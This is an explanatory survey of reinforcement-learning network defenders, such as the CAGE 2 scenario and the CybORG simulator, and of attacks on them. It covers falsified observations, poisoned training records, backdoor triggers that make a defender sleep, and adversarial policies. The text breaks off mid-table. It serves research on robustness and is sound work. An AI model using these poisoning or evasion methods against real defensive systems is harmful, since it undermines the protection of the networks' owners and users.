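# Network-defence simulators as tests of reinforcement-learning agents under attack

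## How a simulated network trains a defender, and how that defender can be attacked

A network-defence simulator is a program that models a computer network, an intruder moving through it and a defender trying to limit the damage. Researchers use these simulators to train defenders by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. This work is called autonomous cyber defence, and it is still at the research stage. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of a widely used benchmark, reports no known case of a defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning.

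Since 2018, researchers have also studied whether such a defender still works when an intruder attacks the defender itself. The intruder might falsify the alerts the defender receives, corrupt the records it learns from, or choose moves that exploit patterns in its behaviour. Following these experiments requires knowing what information a simulated defender receives, what actions it can take and how it is scored.

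### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment over a series of steps. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a single number. The rule that maps observations to actions is the policy, nowadays usually a neural network. The run from a starting state to an end point is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, write the return from step t onwards as

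Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A value below 1 makes distant rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

Most defenders in this field learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy, while a second neural network estimates how much return to expect from each situation. PPO then makes actions that turned out better than the estimate more probable, and those that turned out worse less probable. It limits the size of each adjustment so that one unusual batch cannot undo all earlier learning. Nobody tells the agent which action was correct, so the policy depends entirely on the recorded observations, actions and rewards, and anyone who can edit those records can shape it.

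A chess player sees the whole board, but a network defender does not see the whole network. The standard model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which Hicks and colleagues define as the tuple (S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ). In a network the parts are as follows:

- S is the set of states, i.e. the true condition of every machine, including which ones the intruder controls.
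- A is the set of actions open to the defender.
- P gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the defender's action. It covers the intruder's moves and the chance that an attack fails.
- R is the set of rewards.
- Ω is the set of observations the defender might receive.
- O gives the probability of each observation, given the state and the action. Missed intrusions and false alarms enter here.
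- γ is the discount factor.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Observations need not have this property, because two different states can produce the same alerts. A defender may therefore do better if it remembers what it saw earlier.

### Three kinds of agent, and why they meet in a simulator

By convention, the defender is called the Blue agent and the intruder the Red agent. A Green agent represents ordinary users, whose work the defender should not interrupt and whose harmless activity can set off alerts. Hicks and colleagues point out that the environment is everything except Blue. The intruder's behaviour is therefore part of P, so changing the intruder gives Blue a different problem even if every machine stays the same.

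Blue learns by making mistakes, so it should not begin its training on a working network. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond CAGE*, also considered an emulator, a test network of real or virtual machines on which the actions actually run. They cite an earlier project in which one episode on a small virtualised network took 20 to 30 minutes. At that pace, a million episodes would take 38 to 57 years on a single copy of the network. Even a modest training run would take too long. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained defenders for 2.5 million steps in episodes of 100 steps. Those 25,000 episodes would take roughly a year to a year and a half at emulator speed, and they repeated each run 25 times.

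A simulator replaces the machines with variables, which removes most of that cost. But differences between the simulator and the real network, called the sim-to-real gap, can make a trained policy perform differently once it leaves the simulator.

### The CAGE 2 scenario

The most studied single-defender scenario is the second CAGE Challenge, or CAGE 2. CAGE is a series of public competitions run by a working group of The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence-research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The TTCP CAGE working group's *Call for Submissions* (2022) invited entrants to submit a Blue (defending) agent for the group's simulator, CybORG, between 1 April and 11 July 2022.

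*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), the organisers' own account, describes a small factory network of 13 hosts in three subnets, or sections. The first holds five user machines. The second holds three enterprise servers and the machine the defender works from. The third holds three operational hosts and the operational server, on which the factory depends. Firewalls prevent the user machines from connecting directly to the operational subnet, so an intruder has to pass through the enterprise subnet first.

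Blue observes a string of 52 bits, four for each host. According to *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022), two of the four bits record whether the activity on the host is none, a scan or an exploit. The other two record the intruder's apparent level of access: none, user, or administrator (also called root, meaning full control). These readings are estimates. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024) reconstructs the scenario as a POMDP from its source code. In this model, each host has a hidden intrusion state. The attacker, ordinary clients and random noise all affect the activity signal the defender receives, so a busy user can look like an intruder.

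At each step Blue picks one of 145 actions. Sleep does nothing, and Monitor checks the whole network for signs of trouble. Every other action targets a single host. Analyse inspects the host closely. A decoy action starts a fake service on it, which takes Blue one step and usually makes an attacker lose at least two. Remove clears out an intruder who has only user-level access but fails against one with root access. Restore returns the host to a known good state whatever the intruder's access, but interrupts the host's service.

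Published descriptions disagree on the number of decoys. Kiely and colleagues list eight by name, whereas Wolk and colleagues and *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) count seven. Only eight gives the correct total of 145 actions. Eight decoys plus Analyse, Remove and Restore make 11 targeted actions, which across 13 hosts gives 143, and Sleep and Monitor bring the total to 145. Seven decoys would give 132.

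Red begins with a foothold on one user machine, and Blue can never evict it from there. To take another host, Red discovers the machines on a subnet, scans one of them for services, exploits a service and then escalates its privileges to root. An exploit usually gives Red only user-level access, but the escalation that follows always succeeds unless Blue removes the intruder first. Blue therefore often has only one step in which simply removing the intruder still works. Once Red has root access on the operational server, it can use the Impact action to disrupt the factory.

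The organisers wrote two active attackers that follow fixed rules. B-line is given the layout in advance and takes the shortest route to the operational server. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response* (2024) describes it as working from a predefined list of hosts. Meander starts without the layout and tries to gain privileged access to every host in a subnet before moving to the next. A third script, also called Sleep, never attacks and is used to check whether Blue leaves a healthy network alone. The organisers ran each entry against each script for 30, 50 and 100 steps, with 1,000 episodes per pairing.

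Foley and colleagues found that the two active scripts can be told apart within four steps, because scans of two different hosts in that time indicate Meander. Their defender uses this to choose between a policy trained against Meander and one trained against B-line. This is a sensible way to do well in the competition, but such a defender has learned the scripts as well as the network.

### What an episode costs

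Kiely and colleagues give the reward at each step as

R = −0.1 × (h − 1) − v − b − 10 × i

Here h is the number of ordinary hosts on which Red has root access, and v is the number of servers on which it does. The term b is 1 if Blue used Restore in that step, and i is 1 if Red disrupted the operational server. The reward is never positive, so the best possible return is zero. Subtracting 1 from h avoids penalising Blue for Red's permanent foothold, which only makes sense if the foothold counts as a root compromise. This suggests that Red starts with root access there, as Kiely and colleagues say, rather than user access, as Foley and colleagues say.

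The organisers' baseline scores, which Wolk and colleagues reproduce, are consistent with these figures. A Blue agent that does nothing averages −480.17 against B-line over 50 steps and −1,134.03 over 100, so it loses about 13.1 points per step in the second 50. The formula gives this loss if Red causes a disruption at every step (10 points) and controls three servers (3) and one user machine (0.1).

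A short invented episode shows how a return builds up. To save steps, it begins late in an attack, when Red has root access on one user machine besides the foothold and on one enterprise server. Red moves first in each step, the standard order according to Bates and colleagues, and the penalties for access depend on what Red holds after both sides have moved.

| Step | Red | Blue | Reward | Return so far |
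|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scans the operational server | Monitor | −0.1 − 1 = −1.1 | −1.1 |
| 2 | Exploits it and gains user-level access | Monitor | −0.1 − 1 = −1.1 | −2.2 |
| 3 | Escalates to root access | Analyse the operational server | −0.1 − 2 = −2.1 | −4.3 |
| 4 | Impact | Restore the operational server | −0.1 − 1 − 1 − 10 = −12.1 | −16.4 |
| 5 | Exploits the operational server again, user-level access | Remove | −0.1 − 1 = −1.1 | −17.5 |
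| 6 | Tries again and fails | Restore the enterprise server | −0.1 − 1 = −1.1 | −18.6 |
| 7 | Tries to retake the enterprise server and fails | Start a decoy there | −0.1 | −18.7 |
| 8 | Attacks the decoy | Monitor | −0.1 | −18.8 |

The return is −18.8, and step 4 accounts for almost two thirds of it. If Blue had restored the operational server at step 3 instead of analysing it, Blue would still have lost 2.1 points at that step, because the penalty for restoring replaces the penalty for a compromised server. Red would then have had to use step 4 for a new exploit, which Blue could have removed, and the return would have been −7.8, an improvement of 11 points. Restoring a healthy machine unnecessarily loses only 1 point.

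The released program did not always follow these documented rules. In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found that only certain exploits reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised host, that some intrusions never showed up in Blue's observation, and that the program treated one decoy as another. They published a corrected version together with MiniCAGE, a lightweight rewrite that runs up to about 1,000 times faster when many copies run in parallel. Scores from the original and corrected programs may therefore not be comparable.

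### Four tests under one name

Papers often claim or deny that these defenders have "robustness", but the word can refer to results from at least four different experiments. The experiments differ in what the attacker must know and what the attacker can change.

One experiment tests the trained defender in an unfamiliar network or against an unfamiliar attacker. This measures generalisation, since the attacker isn't targeting the agent itself. The new intruder needs no knowledge of the policy and can change only what Red's ordinary moves affect. The test is hard because each bit of the CAGE 2 observation describes one particular host, and the policy learns facts about that host, such as which decoy suits its operating system. Wolk and colleagues tested the effect of swapping two servers' operating systems after training. They also wrote a variant of the Meander attacker that may attack the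 same machine twice.

An observation attack alters the policy's inputs without changing the network or the policy itself. The attacker needs write access somewhere between the sensors and the agent. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), a paper on provable defences, argues that tampering with sensor data is generally easier than altering an agent's actions or parameters while it runs. Attacks differ in how much the attacker must know. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture, and a black-box attacker as one with little or no knowledge, who may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes an attacker with even less access, who cannot query the policy and knows only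 the number of agents and the size and numerical range of their observations. In one version this attacker can read the observations before changing them, and in the other it can only change them.

In CAGE 2, such tampering means flipping bits. There are 52 ways to flip one bit and 1,326 ways to flip two, so an attacker with query access can try them all at each step. Judging by the invented episode, the most harmful flip would probably be one that hides root access on the operational server, because Blue can lose 11 points for every step that Red controls it. A false alarm may lead to a needless restoration, which loses Blue one point. Random noise from the Green agent seldom changes the right bit at the right moment, so a defender that copes with noise may still fail against a deliberate attack.

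Poisoning happens earlier, while the agent is learning. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024), the attacker can read the stored record of each training episode and edit observations, actions and rewards before the learning algorithm uses them. It cannot rewrite the simulator's code, and it can insert its signal in no more than a fixed share of steps. It does not need the agent's estimates of future reward, since it can approximate them from the records.

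The attacker's aim in their case is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the agent observes a chosen signal, the trigger. The agent should take the attacker's chosen action with high probability when it observes the trigger, and otherwise earn nearly the same return as a clean agent. A poisoned Blue agent could then score normally in every CAGE 2 trial, because no trial contains the trigger, but choose Sleep when the trigger appears. The attacker must be able to produce the trigger after deployment, so NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. Rathbun and colleagues also require forged rewards to stay within the environment's natural range, a restriction that earlier attacks ignored. In CAGE 2, a simple check would catch any reward above zero.

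The remaining experiment trains an opponent, called an adversarial policy, against the finished defender, using only moves that the rules allow. The attacker does not need access to the defender's weights, training records or observation channel, but does need the defender itself, or a faithful copy, held fixed for many thousands of practice episodes. Because Blue is fixed, it becomes part of Red's environment, and finding a good attack is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites an earlier finding that a player trained this way can easily beat a well-trained opponent in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. CAGE 2 did not include this test because its rules allowed only the scripted attackers, but MiniCAGE lets researchers train Red as well as Blue.

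The measure that belongs to this test is exploitability. Write J(B, R) for Blue's expected return when policy B meets attacker R. If R₀ is the attacker Blue trained against, then

exploitability = J(B, R₀) − min over R of J(B, R)

The attacker that reaches the minimum is the best response to B. If a defender averaged −15 against B-line and −60 against its best response, its exploitability would be 45 points. Nobody can compute that minimum exactly in any but the smallest networks, so researchers train an attacker and report how low it drives the defender's score. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is weaker evidence that there is none, since a longer search or a better learning algorithm might have found one.

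## From video games to networks: the first attacks on learned defenders, 2017 to 2019

The first reinforcement-learning agents to be attacked played video games rather than defending computer networks. By 2017 researchers knew that changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel it. They call such an input an adversarial example. Policies were the natural next target, and those that played video games from the screen were the easiest to try.

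### Small changes to pixels and joint readings

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues trained agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with three learning algorithms. They then altered the game images that the trained agents received. In many cases, shifting each pixel by 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 reduced the agent's return by half or more. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of about 0.004, so saving the altered image that way would erase the change.

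Their method, the fast gradient sign method, starts from the action the policy currently prefers. For each pixel, the attacker calculates whether brightening or darkening it would make that action less likely, and then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the harmful direction:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, θ the policy's weights, y the policy's output, and J a loss that grows as the policy moves away from its preferred action. The change to the picture is η, and ε is the size of each pixel's shift. If the policy's output were a simple weighted sum of the pixels, with weights w₁, w₂, …, the attack would change it by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …). The Atari agents receive four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, so this sum has 28,224 terms, and many tiny shifts can add up to a large change in the output.

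The attacker does not need access to the target's policy. Huang and colleagues also calculated the changes on a different agent trained for the same game and applied them to the target. This did less damage, especially when the two agents had used different learning algorithms, but the loss was still significant in most games. The attacker also does not have to interfere all the time. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), Kos and Song altered the picture only when the agent's estimate of its future reward was high, which meant it was probably winning.

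In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) pointed out that all these experiments used pixels, and that images might be unusually easy to attack because they contain so many numbers. They instead attacked agents on control benchmarks whose observations are short lists of measurements, including Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Hopper (a one-legged simulated robot). Their simplest attack adds random noise to the observation several times and keeps the sample that leads the agent to the worst action, according to the agent's own value estimates. Even this attack degraded performance, and a gradient-based version degraded it further.

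Later measurements on Hopper show that a well-chosen change to an agent's observations can do far more damage than random noise. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), an ordinary PPO agent earned about 3,168 points undisturbed and 2,915 under random noise, but only 734 under the best attack of the same maximum size. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) replaced the hand-designed attack with one learned through reinforcement learning, and the score fell to 636. An agent hardened by Pattanaik and colleagues' method kept 1,219 points against the strongest of the older attacks but only 291 against the learned one, fewer than the unprotected agent's 636. A defence that works against existing attacks may therefore offer little protection against a new one.

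### Why a norm suits pixels better than alerts

These experiments share a formal model. The agent should see an observation o, but the attacker replaces it with o + η, subject to

‖η‖ ≤ ε

The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a change, and ε is the attacker's budget. Huang and colleagues compared three norms and scaled the budgets to match. The table shows what ε = 0.001 allows on their 28,224 inputs, and what each norm measures on a list of security alerts whose entries are all 0 or 1.

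| Norm | What it limits | Budget on the Atari input | Size of a change that flips k alert bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | The largest change to any one entry | 0.001 for every entry | 1, whatever k is |
| ℓ₂ | The straight-line distance from the original | 0.168 | √k |
| ℓ₁ | The sum of all the changes | About 28, enough to turn 28 entries from black to white | k |

All three budgets describe meaningful changes to an image. An ℓ∞ budget allows changes across the whole picture that are too small to see. An ℓ₁ budget allows a few conspicuous changes, and in Pong the best ℓ₁ attack drew a false ball below the real one. For the same ε, the ℓ₁ attacks did the most damage.

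The ℓ∞ norm is useless for alert bits, because a budget below 1 allows no change and a budget of 1 allows the attacker to rewrite the entire observation. The other two norms only count flips, regardless of what the bits mean, so in CAGE 2 hiding root access on the operational server is no larger a change than raising a harmless false alarm. Gradients are also less helpful, because bits cannot change by small amounts.

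A more general problem with the model is that a real attacker may not need changes small enough to escape human notice, which is why researchers limited their size. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that work on defences against small changes had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. In one of their examples, a person illegally streaming a boxing match wants to evade an automatic copyright filter. The streamer can crop the picture or film a television screen, since viewers will tolerate any change that leaves the match watchable. Malware can likewise take any form that still does its job. A network intruder is in much the same position, since the intrusion has to keep working. A norm cannot express that requirement.

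Gilmer and colleagues exempted some earlier research on spam, malware and intrusion detection from this criticism. Security researchers had been thinking about what real attackers can change for longer than image-classifier researchers had.

### Winning by odd but legal moves

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) dropped the assumption that the attacker can edit the victim's observations. A pedestrian, for example, can change what a self-driving car's camera records only by acting in front of it. The researchers therefore trained adversarial policies against fixed victims in two-player games.

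The victims were simulated robots that had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps, while the attackers trained for 20 million. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, and the adversarial one won 86%. The adversarial blocker lay contorted on the ground the whole time, and the runner fell over without being touched.

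To find out why, Gleave and colleagues held constant the part of the runner's observation that gives the opponent's position, so the runner could no longer see what the blocker was doing. This blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversarial blocker, but did worse than before against a normal blocker, which now won 78% of the time. So the attack worked through the victim's observations, even though the attacker never edited them. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the result, since opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time in this game.

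Retraining the runner against its new opponent reduced the opponent's win rate to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a fresh attacker against the retrained runner. It won at least as often as the first had, but it used a different method, tripping the runner. The researchers found this encouraging because the runner no longer seemed vulnerable to attacks that worked purely by confusing it.

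### Are networks a more realistic test?

An attack on a Pong agent shows that a policy can fail, but it is hard to say who would want to carry it out. Intruders have a clear reason to attack a network defender, since it is there to keep them out. In *Network Defense is Not a Game*, Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley (2021) expect that intruders will inevitably target the learned defender as well as the network it protects.

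Other features of the task support the same conclusion. A network defender sees only part of the network, whereas a Pong agent sees the whole table. Much of the defender's input consists of discrete events, such as failed logins or reports of a scan, and the intruder causes some of them. The intruder can therefore influence that input through its own actions, as Gleave and colleagues' blocker did. The defender's actions can also disrupt the network's users. Isolating a server stops people from using it, while moving a paddle has no such side effect. In Pong, a missed ball loses a point at once, but a defender's mistake may not affect the reward for some time, because the intruder still has to cross several machines before reaching anything valuable.

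This is a good argument against relying on Atari and single-robot benchmarks, but a weaker one against relying on games in general, since poker also has hidden information and a motivated opponent.

The main objection is that a coarsely simulated network may be no closer to an operational system than Pong is. An agent that plays Pong in an experiment faces the real game, whereas an agent that defends a simulated network faces only somebody's model of one. Wolk and colleagues call the simulator CybORG "high-fidelity", while Foley and colleagues note that another simulator, Yawning Titan, leaves out most details of individual hosts, including their processes and network ports. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) adds that designers have no single correct game to model, and that the game keeps changing. Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley likewise describe network defence as a collection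 of games whose rules are uncertain and may drift. They conclude that researchers should test a defender on a range of networks and attackers, because a score on one fixed configuration is weak evidence of performance on the others.

Network defence is a more realistic problem than Atari, but a simulator is realistic only in the features of real networks that it models. The earliest experiments on poisoned network defenders modelled some of those features.

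### Han and colleagues, 2018: a network of 32 nodes

*Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (Han, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2018) came from the University of Melbourne and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. In software-defined networking, a central program called the controller directs all the switches, so a learned agent can observe and rearrange the network from one place. Han and colleagues built a network of 32 nodes and 48 links in Mininet, a network emulator, and connected their agent to a widely used open-source controller.

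The attacker starts with three nodes and tries to reach a critical server by compromising each node on the path in turn. The defender observes 80 bits, one for each node (compromised or clean) and one for each link (on or off). It has 68 actions: it can isolate and patch any of the 32 nodes, reconnect any of them, move the critical server in one of three ways, or do nothing. Its reward depends on whether the critical server is safe, how many nodes can still reach it, how many nodes are compromised, and a penalty for moving the server. Invalid actions, such as isolating a node that is already isolated, also reduce the reward.

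The set-up includes an opponent with a goal and actions that carry a penalty, but it is otherwise simpler than CAGE 2. Both sides know the complete network layout, the attacker follows a fixed rule, and the defender's detection system catches 90% of compromises and raises no false alarms until someone tampers with it.

Han and colleagues trained two kinds of agent, Double Deep Q-Networks (DDQN) and Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic (A3C). DDQN learns to estimate Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s, and chooses the action with the highest estimate. A3C runs several copies of the agent in parallel and, like PPO, learns both a policy and an estimate of the expected return. Without interference, both agents learned to protect the server by isolating four nodes. DDQN preserved 21 of the 32 nodes and A3C preserved 20.

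Huang and colleagues had attacked finished policies, but Han and colleagues attacked the training process, as Behzadan and Munir had done with game-playing agents in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017). Han and colleagues justified this by assuming that a deployed defender would keep learning from new data, which an intruder could corrupt.

Their first attack reversed the sign of some rewards, so that a good outcome looked bad. The attacker could do this to at most 5% of the agent's recorded experiences and picked those where the reversal would most increase the agent's training error. The error rose and learning took longer, sometimes much longer, but the DDQN agent still found the best actions. Even though the reversals were well chosen, there were apparently too few to change the ranking of the actions. If 5% of rewards were reversed at random,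 an action worth r would still earn 0.95r − 0.05r = 0.9r on average, and the ranking would stay the same.

The second attack falsified the node states. After each step the attacker could make one clean node look compromised and one compromised node look clean, which changed two of the 80 bits. It chose the nodes by trying each in turn and keeping the changes that most reduced the agent's preference for the action it would otherwise have taken next. The attack lowered the average number of preserved nodes from 21 to 3.3 for DDQN and from 20 to 4.9 for A3C.

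Han and colleagues considered this attacker too strong, because over a whole training run it would need to falsify readings from many different nodes. They therefore tested several weaker versions, repeating each set of experiments 15 to 25 times:

- **Fewer nodes.** The attacker could raise false alarms on only two nodes and hide compromises on only two others. The damage was smaller, but the defender still preserved fewer than half as many nodes as it did without an attack.
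- **No access to the defender's model.** The attacker trained an agent of its own and used that to choose the changes. This was only slightly less effective, even when the two agents used different learning algorithms.
- **Less time.** The attacker tampered with only the first three steps of each episode. The attacks became weaker but still worked. This limit is less strict than it sounds, because the best defence consists of only four isolations, so three steps cover most of the decisions that matter.

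In another version, the attacker knew the best sequence of actions in advance and tried to steer the agent away from it. This did more damage than the general attack, particularly to DDQN.

Han and colleagues also tried a simple countermeasure, raising the reward by 5% whenever the agent deliberately chose an action and received a positive reward, because they assumed the attacker was trying to discourage good actions. In a test on DDQN with the restricted choice of nodes, this made training much less vulnerable, though they called the result preliminary.

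Foley and colleagues later cited this study as evidence of the "feasibility and resilience" of learned defenders under poisoning. That description fits the reward experiment fairly well, but not the experiment with false node states, where two wrong bits per step made the defender lose most of its network.

### Han and colleagues, 2019: an attacker who sees part of the network

The first study let the attacker see everything. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019) limited the attacker's view and enlarged the network to 100 nodes and 172 links. The defender still saw the whole network, but the attacker knew either 34 nodes and 46 links or 51 nodes and 80 links, and could spread only along links it knew about.

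The reward in this study shows how the defender pays for its own caution. It receives −1 if it loses the critical server or attempts an invalid action. Otherwise the reward at step t is

rₜ = 1 − α (Uₜ / 100) βᵗ − Cₜ r_c βᵗ − (r_m if the server moves)

where Uₜ is the number of nodes that cannot reach the server, Cₜ is the number of newly compromised nodes, r_c is the penalty for each of these, and r_m is the cost of moving the server. The constants α and β are at least 1. A value of β above 1 makes the same damage more expensive at later steps, which rewards quick solutions. With both constants at 1, a step that leaves eight nodes cut off and has no other losses earns 0.92. The best undisturbed defence preserved 92 nodes against the attacker with the smaller map and 82 against the one with the larger map.

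Han and colleagues ruled out the gradient methods used in the Atari experiments because node states are binary. In preliminary trials they compared random changes, reversed rewards, changes that minimised the defender's reward, and changes that made the best action look unattractive. The last worked best. Random changes did little. Han and colleagues contrasted this with Pattanaik and colleagues' success with random noise, but the two findings do not really conflict, because the earlier attack tried several random samples and kept the one that was worst for the agent.

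The attacker was "black-box" in that it had no access to the defender's model. It trained a substitute DDQN agent on the part of the network it could see and used this agent to choose which readings to falsify. Depending on the experiment, it could raise false alarms on four, six or eight particular nodes and hide compromises on two. At each step it could add one false reading of each kind, or two of each.

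The attack worked against both DDQN and A3C defenders. A significant share of the runs ended with the critical server compromised or with fewer nodes preserved. An attacker who saw 51 nodes usually did more damage than one who saw 34. Adding more false readings did not always do more damage. With six nodes available for false alarms, adding one false reading of each kind per step was more harmful than adding two. Han and colleagues suggest that adding fewer per step allowed the attacker to poison more steps.

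Even the "black-box" attacker had considerable access, since it could write to the defender's training data at every step. Han and colleagues also selected the nodes by first running the attack without restrictions and noting which ones it used most, and the resulting lists differed between the DDQN and A3C defenders. A real outsider could not do this trial run, so the results probably overstate how well the attack would work in practice.

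### Undoing the attack

The reward adjustment from 2018 did not work well on the larger network. Han and colleagues replaced it with a method they call inversion. The attacker looks for false readings that make the agent's best action seem worse, and the defender counters by looking for corrections that make it seem better.

For each recorded experience, the defender finds the action that its current model prefers in the reported state. It then reverses each node's reported condition, one at a time, and calculates how strongly the model would favour that action. It keeps the reversals that raise this value most, up to a fixed number in each direction, and trains on the corrected record. It may also keep the uncorrected record. The defender doesn't need to know which nodes the attacker can see or falsify, but it has to guess how many readings are false.

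Han and colleagues tested inversion against their strongest attack, which created two false alarms and hid two compromises per step. The defender assumed one, two or three of each. The share of runs in which the attacker took the critical server fell from almost 100% to less than 30% on average, so a wrong guess did not make the defence useless.

Han and colleagues also ran the defence with no attack, while the defender wrongly assumed two false readings of each kind. In most cases it still learned the best actions. When DDQN fell short, it preserved only one node fewer than the optimum. The bigger drawback is that the defender has to check all 100 nodes for every experience, which they say slows training significantly, though they give no figure. They hoped to reduce this slowdown by checking only the nodes whose readings matter most.

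Inversion is partly circular, because the defender uses its own model to correct the data that model learns from. If the model already ranks a bad action above better ones, the corrections will tend to reinforce the mistake. A more serious gap is that the attacker in these tests did not know about the defence. In their 2018 paper, Han and colleagues had reviewed a series of defences for image classifiers that failed once attackers took them into account. They did not test inversion in this way, so the 30% figure applies only to an attacker who does not adapt.

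### Could an intruder falsify these readings?

Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021), who introduced the training framework FARLAND in *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*, rejected the premise of both studies. They argued that an intruder would have to tamper with logs and network traffic to change a defender's observations or rewards directly, and that organisations can protect both by ordinary means such as encryption. An intruder who could defeat that protection, they argued, would not need to start by attacking the learned agent. They thought an intruder would more realistically mislead the defender through its own behaviour, for example by imitating ordinary users. They also judged that Han and colleagues' results do not generalise, because the assumptions are too far from real conditions.

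The objection is strongest against the reversed rewards, which an intruder would have to change inside the defender's own records. It is weaker against the hidden compromises. Encryption protects a log entry on its way to the controller, but an intruder with full control of a machine may be able to change what it reports before anything is encrypted. The 2018 experiment fits this case. In the general attack with a restricted choice of nodes, Han and colleagues let the attacker hide compromises on two nodes for each defender, all of them among the three that the attacker held from the start. The false alarms concerned nodes that were clean at the outset, so an intruder would need either to forge another machine's records or to direct enough suspicious activity at it to set off a genuine alert. The second method is the kind of indirect manipulation that Molina-Markham and colleagues had in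 mind.

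## The shared simulators, 2020 to 2024

Han and colleagues built their own network, wrote their own attacker and chose their own reward. When every group does this, nobody can tell whether one defender did better than another because it had learned more or because its network was easier to protect. Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues complained in 2021 that the work in dozens of papers applying reinforcement learning to security was hard to reproduce and generalise.

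Researchers in other areas of reinforcement learning already had a shared software format, OpenAI's Gym, which lets them move a learning algorithm from one environment to another with little extra work. According to *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, this format simplified research, and "cyber gyms" for training defenders followed.

### CybORG and its two modes

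CybORG, one of the first shared simulators, came mainly from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. In *CybORG: An Autonomous Cyber Operations Research Gym*, Baillie, Standen and colleagues (2020) explained that a defender could not learn from a data set alone, because the data would have to include the best decision in every situation and attackers keep changing their methods. They compared the task to Chess960, a form of chess with random starting positions, where players cannot rely on memorised openings. A useful gym would therefore have to vary its networks and attackers, and run millions of episodes efficiently.

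None of the existing environments they reviewed met all their requirements. DETERlab ran on physical hardware and took a long time to set up. Insight could simulate hundreds of hosts on one computer, but it could only train attackers. CANDLES trained both attackers and defenders, but its attacker could discover a new exploit during an operation, something that would take a real team considerable time and resources.

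Standen, Lucas and colleagues designed CybORG to have both a fast simulator and a realistic emulator. In *CybORG: A Gym for the Development of Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2021), they describe defining every action twice, once for each. In the simulator, an action has preconditions and effects. For example, if the target runs a vulnerable service and the attacker can reach it, the program records a new foothold. In the emulator, the same action is a command that runs on virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. An agent can train in the simulator and then be tested in the emulator without any change to its code.

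In their first trial, the researchers trained attackers rather than defenders, on a network of three hosts. They ran each of the 21 trained attackers ten times in the emulator, and 139 of the 210 runs succeeded. Four attackers failed every time, which suggested to them that the simulation had flaws.

*Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response* notes that the public release of CybORG contains only the simulator. Baillie and colleagues had argued that the simulator did not need to be very accurate, because agents could refine their behaviour in the emulator, but that argument does not hold for most later users.

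### What each simulator models

The other groups made different choices about what to include. The table compares five of the simulators, based largely on the survey in *The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026) and the designers' own papers. CybORG's actions and alerts vary by scenario, so its row uses those of CAGE 4, the 2024 competition scenario.

| Simulator | A host is | The defender can | An alert is | The attacker is | Can the attacker learn? | Left out |
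|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CybORG (2020) | A record of its operating system, services, processes and users | Inspect, clean or restore a host, start a decoy, block traffic | Two bits per host: malicious process, malicious connection | A script, in the CAGE challenges | Yes in the 2021 design, no in the challenges | The emulator, in the public release |
| CyberBattleSim (2021) | A node with properties, a value and planted vulnerabilities | Re-image infected nodes, by a built-in rule | Nothing a learner sees: the built-in defender detects intruders with a set probability | An agent that starts with one infected node | Yes | Network traffic and running code |
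| FARLAND (2021) | A node with attributes such as services and open ports | Isolate a host or move it to a decoy network | Counts of events such as file transfers, scans and failed requests | A planning program, which may also try to deceive the defender | It plans its moves but does not train by reinforcement learning | Much of the detail of attacks inside a host |
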